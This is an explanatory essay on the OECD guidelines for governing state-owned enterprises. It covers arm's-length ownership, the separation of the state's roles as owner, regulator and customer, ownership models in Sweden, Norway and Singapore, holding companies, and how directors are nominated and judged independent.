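# The OECD guidelines on state-owned enterprises: arm's-length ownership, board appointments and their fit for an AGI project

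## State-owned enterprises and the purpose of the OECD guidelines

A state-owned enterprise (SOE) is a company that a state owns or controls and that carries on economic activity, such as a railway, power grid, oil producer or state bank. Governments own such companies to supply services that private contractors might supply less reliably, to run natural monopolies (industries where competition is not feasible), to keep a strategic industry in national hands, or to support a failing company on which much else depends. OECD (2025) counted 126 SOEs among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, up from 34 two decades earlier, and together they held a third of the 500 companies' assets. Ninety-one of the 126 have no publicly traded shares, which matters because listing rules and outside shareholders tend to hold a state company to higher standards.

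The main international standard on how governments should own these companies is the Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises, issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries. The Guidelines date from 2005 and were revised in 2015 and 2024. The text now in force is the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024). It covers how the state should act as an owner and takes no position on whether a given activity belongs in public or private hands. It aims to make the state a professional owner, to bring SOEs up to the efficiency, transparency, integrity and accountability of well-run private firms, to keep competition between SOEs and private firms fair, and to support SOEs' sustainability, resilience and long-term value.

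### The chain from the public to the managers

An SOE has more layers between its owners and its managers than a private company does. In a private company, shareholders elect a board, which hires and supervises the managers, and a shareholder who dislikes the result can vote against the directors or sell their shares. In an SOE, the public is the ultimate owner. It elects a legislature, which holds the government to account. The government gives the role of shareholder to an ownership entity, which may be a ministry, an agency or a state-owned holding company. That entity exercises the ownership function, which means it votes the state's shares, sets objectives and takes part in choosing the board. The board (in two-tier systems, the supervisory board) then oversees the managers.

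The OECD describes a "complex chain of agents" whose principals, the people for whom the agents are supposed to act, are remote or hard to identify. Citizens cannot sell their share of the national railway, and few of them could name its directors. At every link in the chain, the person who acts may want something different from the person who delegated. A minister may care about jobs in a marginal district, an official about avoiding blame, and a chief executive about the size of the company. As a matter of principle, the OECD holds that whoever exercises the state's ownership rights owes the public duties much like those a board owes to shareholders, and should act as a trustee.

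### Two opposite failures

A long chain of accountability can fail in two ways. The first is political interference, in which ministers or officials bypass the board and make decisions for political reasons. It is then unclear who is responsible for the results. If a minister chose the site of a new plant, for example, the board cannot fairly be held responsible for the plant's losses. The second is passive ownership, in which the state sets no clear expectations and checks nothing, and insiders begin to run the company for their own benefit.

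Tightening control of state-owned companies after a scandal makes interference more likely, and stepping back to prevent interference makes neglect more likely. The OECD therefore asks the state to be an "informed and active owner" while leaving companies "full operational autonomy" to meet the expectations it has set. This is the arm's-length model, and most of the detailed guidelines are meant to make these two demands compatible. The OECD also traces both failures to unclear or contradictory reasons for owning a company, which may lead officials either to do very little as owners or to intervene in matters that belong to the company. For this reason, it emphasises having an ownership policy, a public document saying why the state owns companies and how it will act as owner.

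Private companies have two further checks on bad management, takeover and bankruptcy, and both are weaker in SOEs. When managers run a listed company badly, its share price falls, and a buyer can profit by acquiring it and replacing them. But nobody can take over a company without the state's consent if the state holds most of the votes. The risk of bankruptcy makes managers and lenders careful only if they believe it can happen. In the 2005 edition, the OECD observed that special legal status largely shielded a number of SOEs from insolvency proceedings, sometimes to keep a public service running. Even without this protection, lenders who expect the treasury to step in have less reason to examine the company's prospects.

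Governments can have good reasons to remove the threat of bankruptcy from SOEs, as in Ukraine. OECD (2026), in a review of the country's more than 3,000 SOEs, reported that preferential financing and moratoria on insolvency had protected these companies under martial law. It accepted that many of the measures had been necessary to keep the economy stable, but warned that prolonged use could distort markets and weaken fiscal discipline.

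The state also makes the law, which creates a difficulty that private owners do not have. When a regulator brings a case against an SOE, it is acting against a company that its own government controls, and this causes friction inside the state. In Ukraine, the same review found that many line ministries (those responsible for policy in a company's sector) combined ownership with regulation or policymaking. The OECD's rule on separating these roles is meant to end this arrangement.

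### When a state controls a company

Whether the guidelines apply to a company depends on what it does and who controls it. An activity is economic if it offers goods or services in a market and a private operator could, in principle, do the same for profit. The number of competitors is irrelevant, so a monopoly qualifies. Compulsory user fees normally do not count as sales, and non-profit or cost-recovery work in the general interest usually falls outside the definition. Legal form matters little, so a statutory corporation, which is created by its own act of parliament, counts as an SOE if large parts of its activities are economic.

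Under the OECD test of 2024, a state controls a company if it is the ultimate beneficial owner of a majority of the voting rights, or if it exercises "an equivalent degree of control" by other means. Several ownership entities acting together count as one. The second limb is the more interesting because it reaches companies in which the state holds few shares or none. What matters is decisive influence, and the OECD lists a number of possible sources:

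- the power to appoint a majority of the board
- the power to appoint the chief executive
- vetoes over matters that carry decisive influence
- preferential, long-term use of all or a substantial part of the company's assets
- in exceptional cases, contracts that confer decisive influence over its decisions.

An enterprise can count as state-owned when the state holds only a minority stake, if a shareholders' agreement gives the state effective control or its direct and indirect holdings together do so. Even a state-granted monopoly may in some cases amount to control in fact.

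A golden share is a special share that gives the state vetoes or other rights beyond its financial stake. The OECD sets no threshold for when a golden share amounts to control; that depends, case by case, on how much power the share confers. For example, if a government could use its golden share only to block a sale of the company to a foreign buyer, it would have no say over directors, budgets or strategy, and it would be hard to argue that the government controls the company. If the share instead let the government name the chief executive, the government would hold one of the powers on the OECD's list. Careful readers could disagree about whether a veto over the annual budget or plant closures amounts to control.

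State influence that comes through "bona fide regulation" would normally not count as control, however heavy it is. This is probably because regulators don't run the companies they regulate. A nuclear regulator can keep a reactor shut for a year, which is more power over revenue than most shareholders ever use, but it does not choose the operator's directors or set its commercial aims, and it applies the same standards to other operators. If regulation counted as control, most banks and airlines would be SOEs and the category would no longer be useful. The exclusion depends on the regulation being "bona fide". A licence condition that officials write to steer one company's business decisions looks much more like ownership, and the definition contains no test for distinguishing such a condition from bona fide regulation.

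Central banks and regulatory agencies generally fall outside the guidelines, even when they have the legal form of a company, because they perform functions that usually belong to general government. Much of the advice would not suit them. For example, the OECD wants SOEs to earn returns comparable to those of private competitors and to do business on commercial terms, which would be a poor basis for a central bank to set interest rates. State-owned commercial banks are covered. The guidelines normally exclude companies that a government holds for a limited and well-defined period because of a bankruptcy or receivership. Some companies do nothing except carry out a public service obligation, meaning a service the state requires and the market would not supply on commercial terms. They need to follow only the relevant provisions, chiefly those on governance, sustainability, integrity and transparency.

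### Legal status and adherents

The guidelines are an annex to a Recommendation of the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body. Recommendations are not legally binding on members, unlike the Council's Decisions. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025), which includes background notes, a Recommendation is a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents, the countries that have formally accepted it, "will do their best" to implement it. The guidelines are also outcomes-based, meaning that the OECD describes the result it wants and leaves each government to reach it through legislation, regulation, a voluntary code or some mixture.

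No court enforces the guidelines, and no country pays a fine for ignoring them. Any pressure to follow them comes from peers. The Working Party on State Ownership and Privatisation Practices, which includes all OECD members and the European Commission, reviews individual countries and must next report to the Council on implementation in 2029. The OECD also surveys national practice, most recently in *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2026* (2026), which covers 58 economies. According to the 2024 text, implementation "still varies considerably between jurisdictions".

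Countries that want to join the OECD are under more pressure to comply. Discussing reforms to Croatia's state companies, Charles Donald of the Working Party said that the OECD's recommendations "aren't mandatory" but are the "acquis" for joining, part of the body of standards a candidate has to accept (Total Croatia News, *Numerous Recommendations Before Croatian Eurozone Membership Provided*). The OECD's *Participation Plan* for its corporate governance committee lists Croatia as one of eight accession candidates, along with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand.

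The Recommendation is addressed to OECD members and any non-member that has adhered to it. A non-member must first pass a review of whether its ownership practices and company governance allow it to "credibly associate itself" with the text. The Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Ukraine Adheres to the OECD Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2026) reported the OECD's decision on 1 April 2026 on the latest case, Ukraine, after five years of work. Yet the OECD review presented at the same session still found scattered ownership, incomplete boards and persistent delays in appointments. Adherence is therefore better read as a judgement that a country's framework and direction are credible than as proof that it complies. Russia associated itself with the 2015 edition, but the Council suspended its participation in March 2022. China, which has a very large state sector, attends the Working Party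 only by invitation.

### Seven chapters, three editions

The 2024 guidelines have seven chapters:

1. *Rationales for state ownership*: why the state owns companies, and the ownership policy in which it explains itself.
2. *The state's role as an owner*: how the ownership entity should use its powers, and where it should stop.
3. *State-owned enterprises in the marketplace*: competitive neutrality, the principle that state-owned and private companies compete under the same rules.
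4. *Equitable treatment of shareholders and other investors*: protection for those who own shares alongside the state.
5. *Disclosure, transparency and accountability*: reporting, audit and risk management to the standard of listed companies.
6. *The composition and responsibilities of the boards*: who sits on them and what they decide, including the hiring and removal of the chief executive.
7. *State-owned enterprises and sustainability*: environmental and social expectations, and relations with workers, creditors and communities.

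Work on the first edition began in June 2002, when an OECD steering group asked for a set of non-binding guidelines. The guidelines came out in 2005 with six chapters. They defined a state-owned enterprise loosely, as one in which the state had "significant control" through full, majority or significant minority ownership. The OECD Council only invited governments to take due account of the text. The OECD then produced more detailed work. *Twenty Years of OECD Guidelines for State-Owned Enterprises*, a short history by GUBERNA, the Belgian institute of directors, describes a 2010 guide on accountability and transparency and a 2013 study of boards that drew on practice in more than 30 economies.

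In 2015 the OECD Council recommended that governments follow the guidelines, having previously only invited them to do so. The 2015 text added an opening chapter on the reasons for state ownership and a proper control test, based on a majority of voting shares or an equivalent degree of control. It also recommended that independent directors have no interests in or ties to the company, its managers, other major shareholders or the ownership entity that could jeopardise their objective judgement, though its definitions section noted that the meaning of independence varied from country to country.

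The 2024 revision explained both control and independence more fully. One stated purpose, according to the consultation draft (OECD 2023), was to explain in more detail when a state controls a company without majority ownership. The 2015 edition gave few examples beyond legal stipulations, company articles and shareholders' agreements. The 2024 edition added the powers to appoint most directors or the chief executive, the use of assets and the effect of monopoly rights. It also dropped an explicit exclusion for certain indirect stakes of less than ten percent, but kept a narrower one for votes held through asset managers and institutional investors such as pension funds.

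The OECD guidelines now define independence broadly in their opening terms. An independent director has no material interest in the company beyond a director's fee, and no relationship with the company, its managers, the state or other major shareholders that could compromise objective judgement. The state here means the state as a whole, not only the ownership entity, so civil servants, public officials and elected politicians cannot count as independent. This does not by itself keep them off boards, which is governed by the nomination rules, but a government cannot claim the OECD's support for calling a board of its own officials independent.

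The 2024 revision gave sustainability its own chapter, which, according to the foreword, also absorbed the former chapter on stakeholders and responsible business. A state with sustainability goals should now turn them into concrete expectations for its companies, and boards should build them into strategy and risk management. The stated purpose of ownership changed to match, from maximising value for society "through an efficient allocation of resources" in 2015 to maximising *long-term* value, efficiently and sustainably, in 2024. The added goals are in some tension with the diagnosis of interference and neglect, since each one gives a minister another reason to step in. As a procedural safeguard, the state should, under the guidelines, include the goals in its published ownership policy and pursue them through regular dialogue with the board.

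## Separating the state as owner from the state as regulator, policymaker and customer

A government that owns a railway usually also writes transport policy, licenses competing operators and pays for some of the railway's services. Guideline III.A of the 2024 text calls for "a clear separation" between the ownership function and any other state function that may influence the company's market conditions, particularly market regulation and policymaking. The OECD argues that a state combining these roles is both a major player in the market and its arbitrator. For example, a private train operator would have to seek its licence from the ministry that collects its rival's dividends, and even an honest refusal would look like protection of the state's investment. The OECD regards complete and transparent separation as a "fundamental prerequisite" for fair competition and as a defence against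 undue political influence.

Officials who regulate an industry or make policy for it should not also act as owner of the state's companies in that industry. But the OECD writes of separate "government functions" and does not say how far apart they must be. Guideline II.D, on how to organise ownership, even allows a sector ministry to hold the ownership function. A government could therefore leave a power company with its energy ministry, move energy policy to a different unit of that ministry, and say that it complies. This separation would be weak, because both units would answer to the same minister, who could settle their disagreements in private.

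Under the annotation to Guideline III.A, the state should also separate the ownership function from any part of its administration that might be a client or main supplier of the company. A ministry that buys from a company it owns has an interest in a low price as the buyer and a high price as the owner. This conflict matters most where the state dominates demand, as it does for weapons and may do for some AI systems. The OECD wants governments to deal with perceived conflicts as well as real ones, so avoiding actual conflicts is not enough if outsiders have good reason to suspect them.

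The separated bodies can still talk to each other, and the OECD expects them to co-ordinate. An ownership entity can, for example, ask the energy ministry how much generating capacity the country will need.

### A ministry that owns, regulates and buys from a power company

Suppose an energy ministry owns 70 percent of a power company and private investors own the rest. The ministry also sets the tariff households pay and buys electricity for public buildings. Each year the company sells 5 million megawatt-hours to households and 1 million to the ministry, and the market price is €50 per megawatt-hour.

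The ministry sets the household tariff. Every euro it adds to the price brings the company another €5 million a year, and the state receives 70 percent of any dividend paid from that money, so the ministry has a reason to favour the company over households. Before an election it has the opposite incentive, and may freeze the tariff and leave the company to postpone maintenance. It also rules on applications from private generators that want to compete with its own company. A regulator that holds no shares would not have the conflict between dividends and fair prices. Transferring the shares to another ministry would also remove that conflict, but the energy minister could still freeze the tariff before an election. Separating owner from regulator is not enough to prevent that, because the regulator also needs some independence from ministers.

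Combining ownership with policymaking can also hide the cost of a policy. Suppose the energy ministry wants the company to supply remote islands at the mainland price, which would lose €20 million a year. As owner, the ministry can ask the chair privately, and the loss is then absorbed into the company's accounts without a vote in parliament. If another ministry held the shares, the energy minister would have to make the request openly, as a public service obligation. Under the guidelines, the state should identify such an obligation, disclose its net cost and fund it separately. The compensation has to roughly match that cost, because underpayment weakens the company and overpayment subsidises the business in which it competes with private firms.

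Finally, the ministry is a customer. If it pays €40 per megawatt-hour instead of €50, it saves €10 million on its purchasing budget and the company earns €10 million less. Ignoring tax, the state bears €7 million of this through its shares and the private investors bear €3 million. If the ministry pays €60, it gives the company a €10 million subsidy that doesn't appear in any subsidy budget, and a private generator that offered €50 loses the contract. The remedy is to give the shares to a body that doesn't buy the electricity and to make the buyer hold an open tender. The OECD asks for open and competitive procurement whether a state company is the bidder or the purchaser, and for market-consistent terms in all dealings between the state and its companies.

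Moving the shares to the finance ministry would resolve most of these conflicts, and many governments do roughly that. But a finance ministry has conflicts of its own. It wants dividends for the budget, and it also controls the budget that pays for public service obligations, so it can underpay the company and then complain about poor returns. It may also write banking policy, which makes it the line ministry for state-owned banks. Giving it their shares would then create the same conflict that the move removes for a power company.

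### Ways of organising ownership

Guideline II.D asks governments to centralise ownership in a single entity or, if this is not possible, to have a designated body co-ordinate it across government. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* sorts national arrangements into five models and treats the state-owned holding company as a form of centralisation. No country fits one model without exceptions. Just over half of the 55 jurisdictions it classified had centralised or co-ordinated arrangements. The OECD defines the models by who exercises ownership, so the last column below is an inference about where the state's other roles sit under each model.

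| Model | Who votes the shares | Who sets objectives | Where policy and regulation sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One department, ministry or agency, for all or most companies | The same body | Outside the owner, in line ministries and regulators |
| Co-ordinating agency | Line ministries | Line ministries, with advice and monitoring from the agency | Policy in the owning ministry; regulation there or in a separate regulator |
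| Dual | Two ministries together | Usually the finance ministry for financial targets and a line ministry for policy | Policy in one of the two owners |
| Twin-track | Two institutions, each with its own portfolio | Each institution for its own companies | Depends on the other duties of the two institutions |
| Dispersed | A different line ministry for each company or sector | The same line ministry | Policy in the owning ministry; regulation there unless a separate regulator exists |
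| Holding company | A state-owned company, whose own shares the state holds | The holding company for its subsidiaries; the state for the holding company | Outside the holding company, but possibly in the ministry above it |

Countries as different as Germany, Japan and Mexico use dispersed ownership, which can reproduce the power-company example in every sector. The OECD observes that the public may come to see the companies as an extension of the minister's powers. A fair argument for dispersed ownership is that an energy ministry knows more about power stations than a finance ministry does. The guidelines themselves call for sector knowledge in the ownership entity, which a central owner has to hire or do without.

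A co-ordinating agency, as in India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes the state's messages to companies more consistent. The agency may write the overall ownership policy, spread common practices and monitor performance. But line ministries keep the formal ownership rights, so a minister who dislikes the agency's advice can usually vote the shares against it. A country can therefore meet Guideline II.D, which accepts co-ordination as a fallback, and still fall short of Guideline III.A. The OECD suggests making some functions, such as board nomination, independent of individual sector ministries by giving them outright to the co-ordinating body.

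Dual ownership, which the OECD finds in countries including Australia, Brazil and Switzerland, brings disputes between owner and policymaker into the open because each has its own minister. If the finance ministry wants a bigger dividend and the transport ministry wants cheaper fares, the two ministers have to argue it out. But the board may receive contradictory orders, or use each minister as an excuse for disappointing the other. The OECD thinks the model could balance passivity against excessive intervention if the two ministries' responsibilities are well defined. The separation is still incomplete, because the policymaker shares in the ownership role.

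Belgium, China, Malaysia and Türkiye have twin-track systems, in which two owners each hold a portfolio of companies. Problems are likely at the boundary between the portfolios. The two owners may set different return targets or disclosure rules for companies that compete with each other, and a company may lobby to move to the more lenient owner.

Centralisation takes the sector ministry out of ownership and lets the state pool scarce expertise in finance and board recruitment. It fails if the central body has too few staff to know what its companies are doing. The central body may also own companies that trade with each other, such as a power company, the mine that sells it coal and the railway that buys its electricity. It could then shift profit between them to rescue a weak company or make a favoured one look better. The guidelines require market-consistent terms for transactions between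 state companies, which limits this risk, but the companies still share an owner.

### Sweden, Norway and Singapore

Sweden is close to the centralised model. A specialised organisation within the Government Offices (Regeringskansliet), the ministries' joint administration, manages the state's companies, recruits directors and meets regularly with each chair and chief executive. According to the OECD's 2024 survey, the 2020 ownership policy made the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation the main manager of the portfolio. That role has since moved to the Ministry of Finance. When Regeringskansliet's annual report on the companies, *Årlig information om bolag med statligt ägande 2025* (2026), came out in July 2026, the energy minister sat in the Ministry of Climate and Enterprise, so an energy company such as Vattenfall had its owner and its policymaker in different ministries. The minister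 for financial markets sat in the Ministry of Finance, so a state-owned bank would have both in the same ministry.

The Swedish Government's *State Ownership Policy 2025* (2025) "mainly follows" the OECD guidelines, but its clause on the state's roles is milder than Guideline III.A. Under the clause, responsibility for managing a company "typically" does not lie with the units that regulate it. Those units can be in the same ministry as the units that manage the company, and "typically" allows exceptions. The clause does not mention the state's roles as policymaker and customer.

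Sweden does use other means to separate policymaking from ownership. The Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, decides whether a company has a public policy assignment, such as providing a service that the market would not. The owner then turns the assignment into an instruction at the company's general meeting and must specify how the state will pay for it. For the development finance company Swedfund, for example, the Ministry of Finance manages the state's ownership and nominates the board, while the Ministry of Foreign Affairs is responsible for development cooperation policy.

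Videberg Kraft will be a better test of the Swedish separation than Swedfund is. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Swedish state will take 60 percent of the company, which Vattenfall set up in 2025 to finance, build and run new nuclear reactors. Vattenfall will keep 20 percent, and a consortium backed by 17 industrial companies already holds the other 20 percent. The transfer should take place in the second half of 2027. The state will then own 60 percent of the project directly and 20 percent through Vattenfall, while also making energy policy and regulating nuclear safety. Ministers who want reactors will have a strong interest in seeing them finished, but an owner with commercial aims has to be able to conclude that they cost too much, and it is not yet clear whether the ownership unit could say so.

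Norway divides its state-owned companies by purpose. The Norwegian Government's *Statens eierrapport 2025* reports that thirteen ministries managed the state's 68 directly owned companies at the end of 2025. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, through its Ownership Department, manages most of the companies that mainly compete with others and from which the state wants the highest possible return over time within sustainable limits. The ministry's *What the State owns* (2026) values these holdings at NOK 1,073 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the 68 companies, however, mainly do not compete with others and exist to achieve policy goals in a particular sector. Many of these remain with other ministries.

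This is a reasonable reading of Guideline III.A if its purpose is fair competition, since a company without competitors cannot easily distort a market. It fits less well with the annotation, where the OECD specifically warns against combining ownership and policymaking when a company delivers public policy. The combination can confuse the company's goals even if no private firm suffers. Norway in effect accepts this risk to keep its policy companies close to the ministries whose goals they serve.

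Norway's main safeguard is Article 19 of its Constitution, which makes ministers responsible for administering the state's shares and allows the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, to instruct the government on ownership. The Storting has no direct relationship with the companies. According to the Norwegian Government's *How state ownership is exercised*, its resolutions bind a company only if the company's general meeting adopts them or the Storting puts them into law. The minister also needs the Storting's authority to change the state's stake, and the Auditor General examines how ministries behave as owners.

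These audits have some force. In Stortinget's *Innst. 114 S*, a report from the 2025–2026 session, the Auditor General accepted that the ownership policy does not expressly require ministries to publish their assessments of whether companies meet the state's expectations, but also pointed to the state's stated aim of being open about how it acts as an owner. Thirteen ministries make such assessments, and outsiders who cannot read them will find it hard to tell whether a ministry is a demanding owner or a passive one.

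Singapore puts an investment company, Temasek, between the government and most of its state-owned businesses. Temasek owns its assets outright and does not manage money on the government's behalf. Its sole shareholder is the Minister for Finance. Temasek explains that the Minister is a body corporate under a 1959 act, so the office holds the shares, whoever the minister is. Temasek also has a separate mandate and management from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator.

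Temasek (2023) describes itself as "not state-directed". Neither the government nor the President of Singapore takes part in its investment or business decisions, except to protect past reserves, which are those Temasek accumulated before the current government's term. Under Temasek's *Governance and Leadership* rules, the board and chief executive must obtain the President's approval before drawing on them. A fall in an investment's market value does not count as a draw, nor does a realised loss if Temasek sold at fair market value. The President can therefore stop a government from spending its predecessors' savings but has no say over bad investments. Temasek applies the same arm's-length principle to its portfolio companies. In its 2019 charter, it said that it promotes good boards in these companies but does not direct their business decisions or operations.

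Three parties divide the roles that the energy ministry combined in the example. The finance minister owns Temasek, Temasek owns the companies, and other public bodies make policy and regulate. The formal design is clear, but this account of it comes from Temasek's own documents. They are good evidence of the rules but weak evidence of what ministers and directors say to each other in private.

### Whether centralisation concentrates too much power

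An obvious objection to Guideline II.D is that it concentrates the power to choose boards and vote shares across the whole state sector. If ownership is dispersed, a corrupt energy minister can plunder the energy companies, but a corrupt head of a central ownership entity can also plunder the banks, the ports and the telephone network, and can use the contracts, loans and jobs of all these companies to reward supporters in every region.

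The OECD partly concedes this. It recommends centralisation only if the state can give the central body enough resources and shield it from irregular practices. It warns that in countries with weak rule of law, poor governance or high perceived corruption, "pooling large amounts of corporate powers" in a central entity may carry risks, which a government should consider when choosing a model. The warning is sensible but not very helpful, because the OECD sets no threshold for when the rule of law is too weak and does not say which model such a country should choose instead.

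Suppose ten ministries each own a tenth of the state sector, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of capture by a corrupt group. On average, the country loses control of a tenth of its state companies. The average loss is the same if one central body owns everything and has a 10 percent chance of capture. But with ten ministries, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is captured and almost no chance that all ten are. With one central body, there is a 90 percent chance of losing no companies and a 10 percent chance of losing all of them.

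Centralisation is then the better choice if it makes capture less likely. It may do so, because auditors, journalists and members of parliament can watch one body more easily than ten, and one body can afford better staff. But more people will try to capture it, because it controls more. Losing everything at once may also be more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because a group that controls the banks and the broadcaster along with the power company is much harder to vote out. The assumption of independence matters too. If one president already appoints and dismisses all ten ministers at will, dispersed ownership is still inefficient but offers little protection.

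The guidelines' main safeguard is accountability. The central entity should be independent or under a single minister, and should report to the legislature on its own performance, using reliable figures. The OECD would limit prior approval by the legislature to major matters, such as large transactions, significant changes in the size of the state sector or changes to the overall ownership policy, so that the legislature does not become another manager. The Swedish and Norwegian rules on changes in shareholdings are stricter versions of this check. The safeguard works only if the legislature is willing to confront the government, and countries with weak rule of law, where the danger is greatest, often lack such a legislature.

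A state can separate ownership from its other roles without putting all its companies under one owner. Moving the power company's shares from the energy ministry to any capable body that neither regulates electricity nor buys much of it would satisfy Guideline III.A, at least for that company. A country that distrusts a single owner could spread its companies over two or three such bodies and give board nominations to a separate commission. It would lose some consistency and expertise, but no single appointment would give someone control of the whole state sector. For Ukraine, which the OECD classified in 2024 as having dispersed ownership, the OECD's 2026 review recommended stronger co-ordination of ownership, which can stop well short of a single owner for every company.

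### Holding companies and the point of capture

Governments often present a holding company as a way to prevent political interference, because it puts a commercial board between the minister and the operating companies. The OECD says this can shield companies from day-to-day interference in some contexts. A holding company under ordinary company law can also buy, restructure and sell businesses more quickly than a ministry. But the OECD adds that a holding company may be unsuitable if its own governance is vulnerable to political interference. In most cases, the choice depends on that vulnerability.

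A minister may want a cousin's firm to win a contract from the state power company. If a holding company owns the power company, the minister has to persuade the holding company's board, which has to press the power company's board, which has to overrule its managers. At each step someone may refuse or leave a record. But these steps offer little protection if the minister can dismiss the holding company's directors at will. The minister can then appoint friendly directors, who can replace the board of every subsidiary. This gives the minister control of the whole portfolio through a single board, which is further from parliament's oversight than a ministry would be.

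The holding company may also escape some ordinary checks. Under the guidelines, when the state holds a company through a parent, the parent exercises the owner's responsibilities, including the owner's part in nominating the subsidiary's board. The OECD says that reporting through an intermediary should not dilute the companies' own accountability to the legislature, but a longer chain makes this harder to enforce. In Austria and Portugal, according to the OECD, the ownership entities are holding companies that draw on their subsidiaries' dividends. This means they don't have to negotiate staff and pay every year, but it weakens one of parliament's means of control.

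The corporate form does not by itself separate the state's roles either. The finance ministry is the shareholder in 11 of the 14 countries for which the OECD lists holding companies, which usually puts some distance between the owner and the sector ministries. But if the energy ministry owned the power company through a holding company, and still set tariffs and bought electricity, all three conflicts in the example would remain. Bulgaria has separate holding companies for energy, railways and water, among others. A holding company for one sector groups related businesses, but its existence does not show whether the ministry above it also makes policy for that sector.

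A holding company therefore tends to move the risk of capture up to its own board, and it insulates the companies it owns only to the extent that someone protects that board. In a 2009 letter to the *Straits Times*, a Singapore newspaper, Temasek explained that appointing, renewing or removing its directors requires the President's concurrence, under constitutional safeguards that the government had introduced eighteen years earlier. A finance minister therefore could not install a more obedient board alone. Temasek was replying to a reader who had raised concerns about the ties of seven of its nine directors, and a veto over appointments only partly addresses that kind of concern. If the President, the minister and the directors all come from the same small circle, they may agree on who should sit on the board without anyone breaking a rule. Countries that copy the holding company without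 an independent veto over its board would have even less protection.

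## How directors and chief executives are chosen and removed

A minister who is not allowed to give a company orders can still try to fill its board with people who will follow the minister's wishes without being told. The arm's-length model therefore depends heavily on appointments. Under Guideline II.F.2, the state should establish "well-structured, merit-based and transparent" nomination processes and take an active part in them. Guidelines VI.B to VI.E cover the board's power over the chief executive, the qualifications of directors and the limits on political appointees.

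### From board evaluation to appointment

Choosing new directors starts with evaluating the current board. The board should regularly assess its own work and mix of skills, overseen by the chair, and the OECD recommends an external review at least once every three years. The owner can then see what the board lacks, for example that nobody at a power company understands electricity trading. The OECD warns against using evaluations to "deselect" individuals, because directors who fear a bad evaluation may stop asking hard questions. Ministers have no formal part in the evaluation, but they often decide who chairs the board, and a chair who wants to please the minister can describe a difficult colleague as a poor fit.

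The ownership entity then draws up a profile of the skills and experience that the board and its committees need, given the company's long-term strategy. The board can make recommendations about the profile, and the chair should help to settle it. The profile is probably the easiest place for a minister to interfere without leaving evidence, because it can be written to fit one person without naming them. If the minister's former adviser is a lawyer who once negotiated rail concessions, the profile can ask for a lawyer with experience of rail concessions. The adviser could then be appointed even if every later step is carried out honestly.

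To find candidates, the OECD suggests using recruitment firms or international advertisements, along with a database of qualified people that the ownership entity builds through open competition. A minister can put names forward and may also influence the choice of recruitment firm, which needs to satisfy its client to be hired again. The OECD's 2024 survey noted that directors of state companies seem to earn significantly less than those of private companies, and that this had reportedly made it harder to recruit competent people in several countries. If a government keeps directors' pay very low, the pool will include fewer strong outsiders, and loyal insiders will look better by comparison.

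Under the guidelines, a nomination committee, a specialised commission or a "public board" may be useful for shortlisting candidates, so a government can follow Guideline II.F.2 without having one. A committee with fixed terms and outside members adds more independence than one made up of the minister's own officials, which adds little, provided that the minister can appoint only people on the committee's list. The OECD does not specify any of these features.

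Candidates should also undergo background checks, including asset declarations where appropriate, against criteria the state has set in advance. A minister can press the vetters to overlook a friend's business interests, or to delay an unwelcome candidate until that person takes another job. The guidelines set no deadline that would prevent such a delay.

The state should publish its proposed nominations before the general meeting, with information on each candidate's background, integrity and expertise. The same applies if the ownership entity appoints directors without a meeting. Publication makes it embarrassing to nominate someone with no relevant experience. But the public sees only the people the government proposes, so it can judge whether they are qualified and cannot tell whether the government passed over a better candidate.

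At the last step, the state votes its shares at the general meeting or the ownership entity signs the appointment. The minister may choose among the candidates, refuse them all or do nothing. Doing nothing is also a form of power, because empty seats may leave the board without a quorum or an independent majority. The OECD's 2026 review of Ukraine found such delays in filling board seats.

### Who may sit on the board

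Guideline VI.D recommends "an appropriate number" of independent directors, enough to counterbalance any state representatives, and lets governments decide the number. The OECD's 2024 definition of an independent director rules out financial interests and compromising ties to the company, its owners or the state. It also rules out ties to institutions and interest groups with a direct interest in the company's operations, such as a trade association of its suppliers. The state should select independent directors on merit, and they should have an "independent mindset".

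The definition joins the conditions on interests and relationships with "or", but the OECD must mean both to apply. Otherwise a civil servant who owned no shares would qualify, and the definition expressly excludes civil servants. The OECD also considers it good practice to exclude people with marital, family or other personal ties to the company's executives or controlling shareholders.

The OECD began measuring ties to the state only recently. Its 2024 survey compared national rules with an older benchmark built from the 2015 edition. According to the OECD, that benchmark covered past jobs at the company, shareholdings, business dealings, family ties and term limits. It did not list a test for being a civil servant.

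The 2024 definition of independence still leaves a gap around party loyalty. A campaign strategist or large party donor who holds no public office is neither an official nor an elected politician, so they fail the test only if someone decides that the relationship creates a conflict of interest. The government that wants to appoint them often makes that decision. A board made up of the ruling party's friends could therefore formally count as independent.

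Under Guideline VI.E, politicians who can "materially influence the operating conditions" of state companies should not sit on their boards. The annotation names heads of state and government, ministers, secretaries of state, heads of regulatory agencies and their deputies. The guideline is harder to apply to ordinary members of parliament. A member of the energy committee who helps write the tariff law can clearly affect a power company, but a backbencher with no such role may not be able to.

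The OECD recommends that former politicians of this kind wait for a "predetermined" cooling-off period before joining a board, but it doesn't specify a length. A government that has fixed the period in advance still cannot easily shorten it for a colleague who has just lost a seat. Latvia, for example, requires civil servants and ministerial officials who join boards to have had no involvement with a political party for the previous 24 months. Brazil put cooling-off periods into a 2016 law that politicians later contested.

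Civil servants may serve on the board if the state nominates them on merit and applies conflict-of-interest rules to them. They need the same competence as other directors and carry the same legal responsibility. They should not take part in regulatory decisions about the company or have other obligations that would stop them from acting in its interest. The OECD also advises against filling a board with too many officials. These conditions work better against conflicts that can be declared on a form, such as shares in a supplier, than against an official's hope of promotion, which may depend on a minister who favours a project the board is considering.

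### Why directors are not delegates

Under Guideline VI.A, all directors must act in the best interest of the company and its shareholders. They should not represent whoever chose them, whether that was the state, a private shareholder or the workforce. In the earlier power company example, the ministry's €10 discount on electricity cost the private shareholders €3 million a year. A director who votes for the discount because the ministry asked for it is taking that money from shareholders to whom the director owes a duty.

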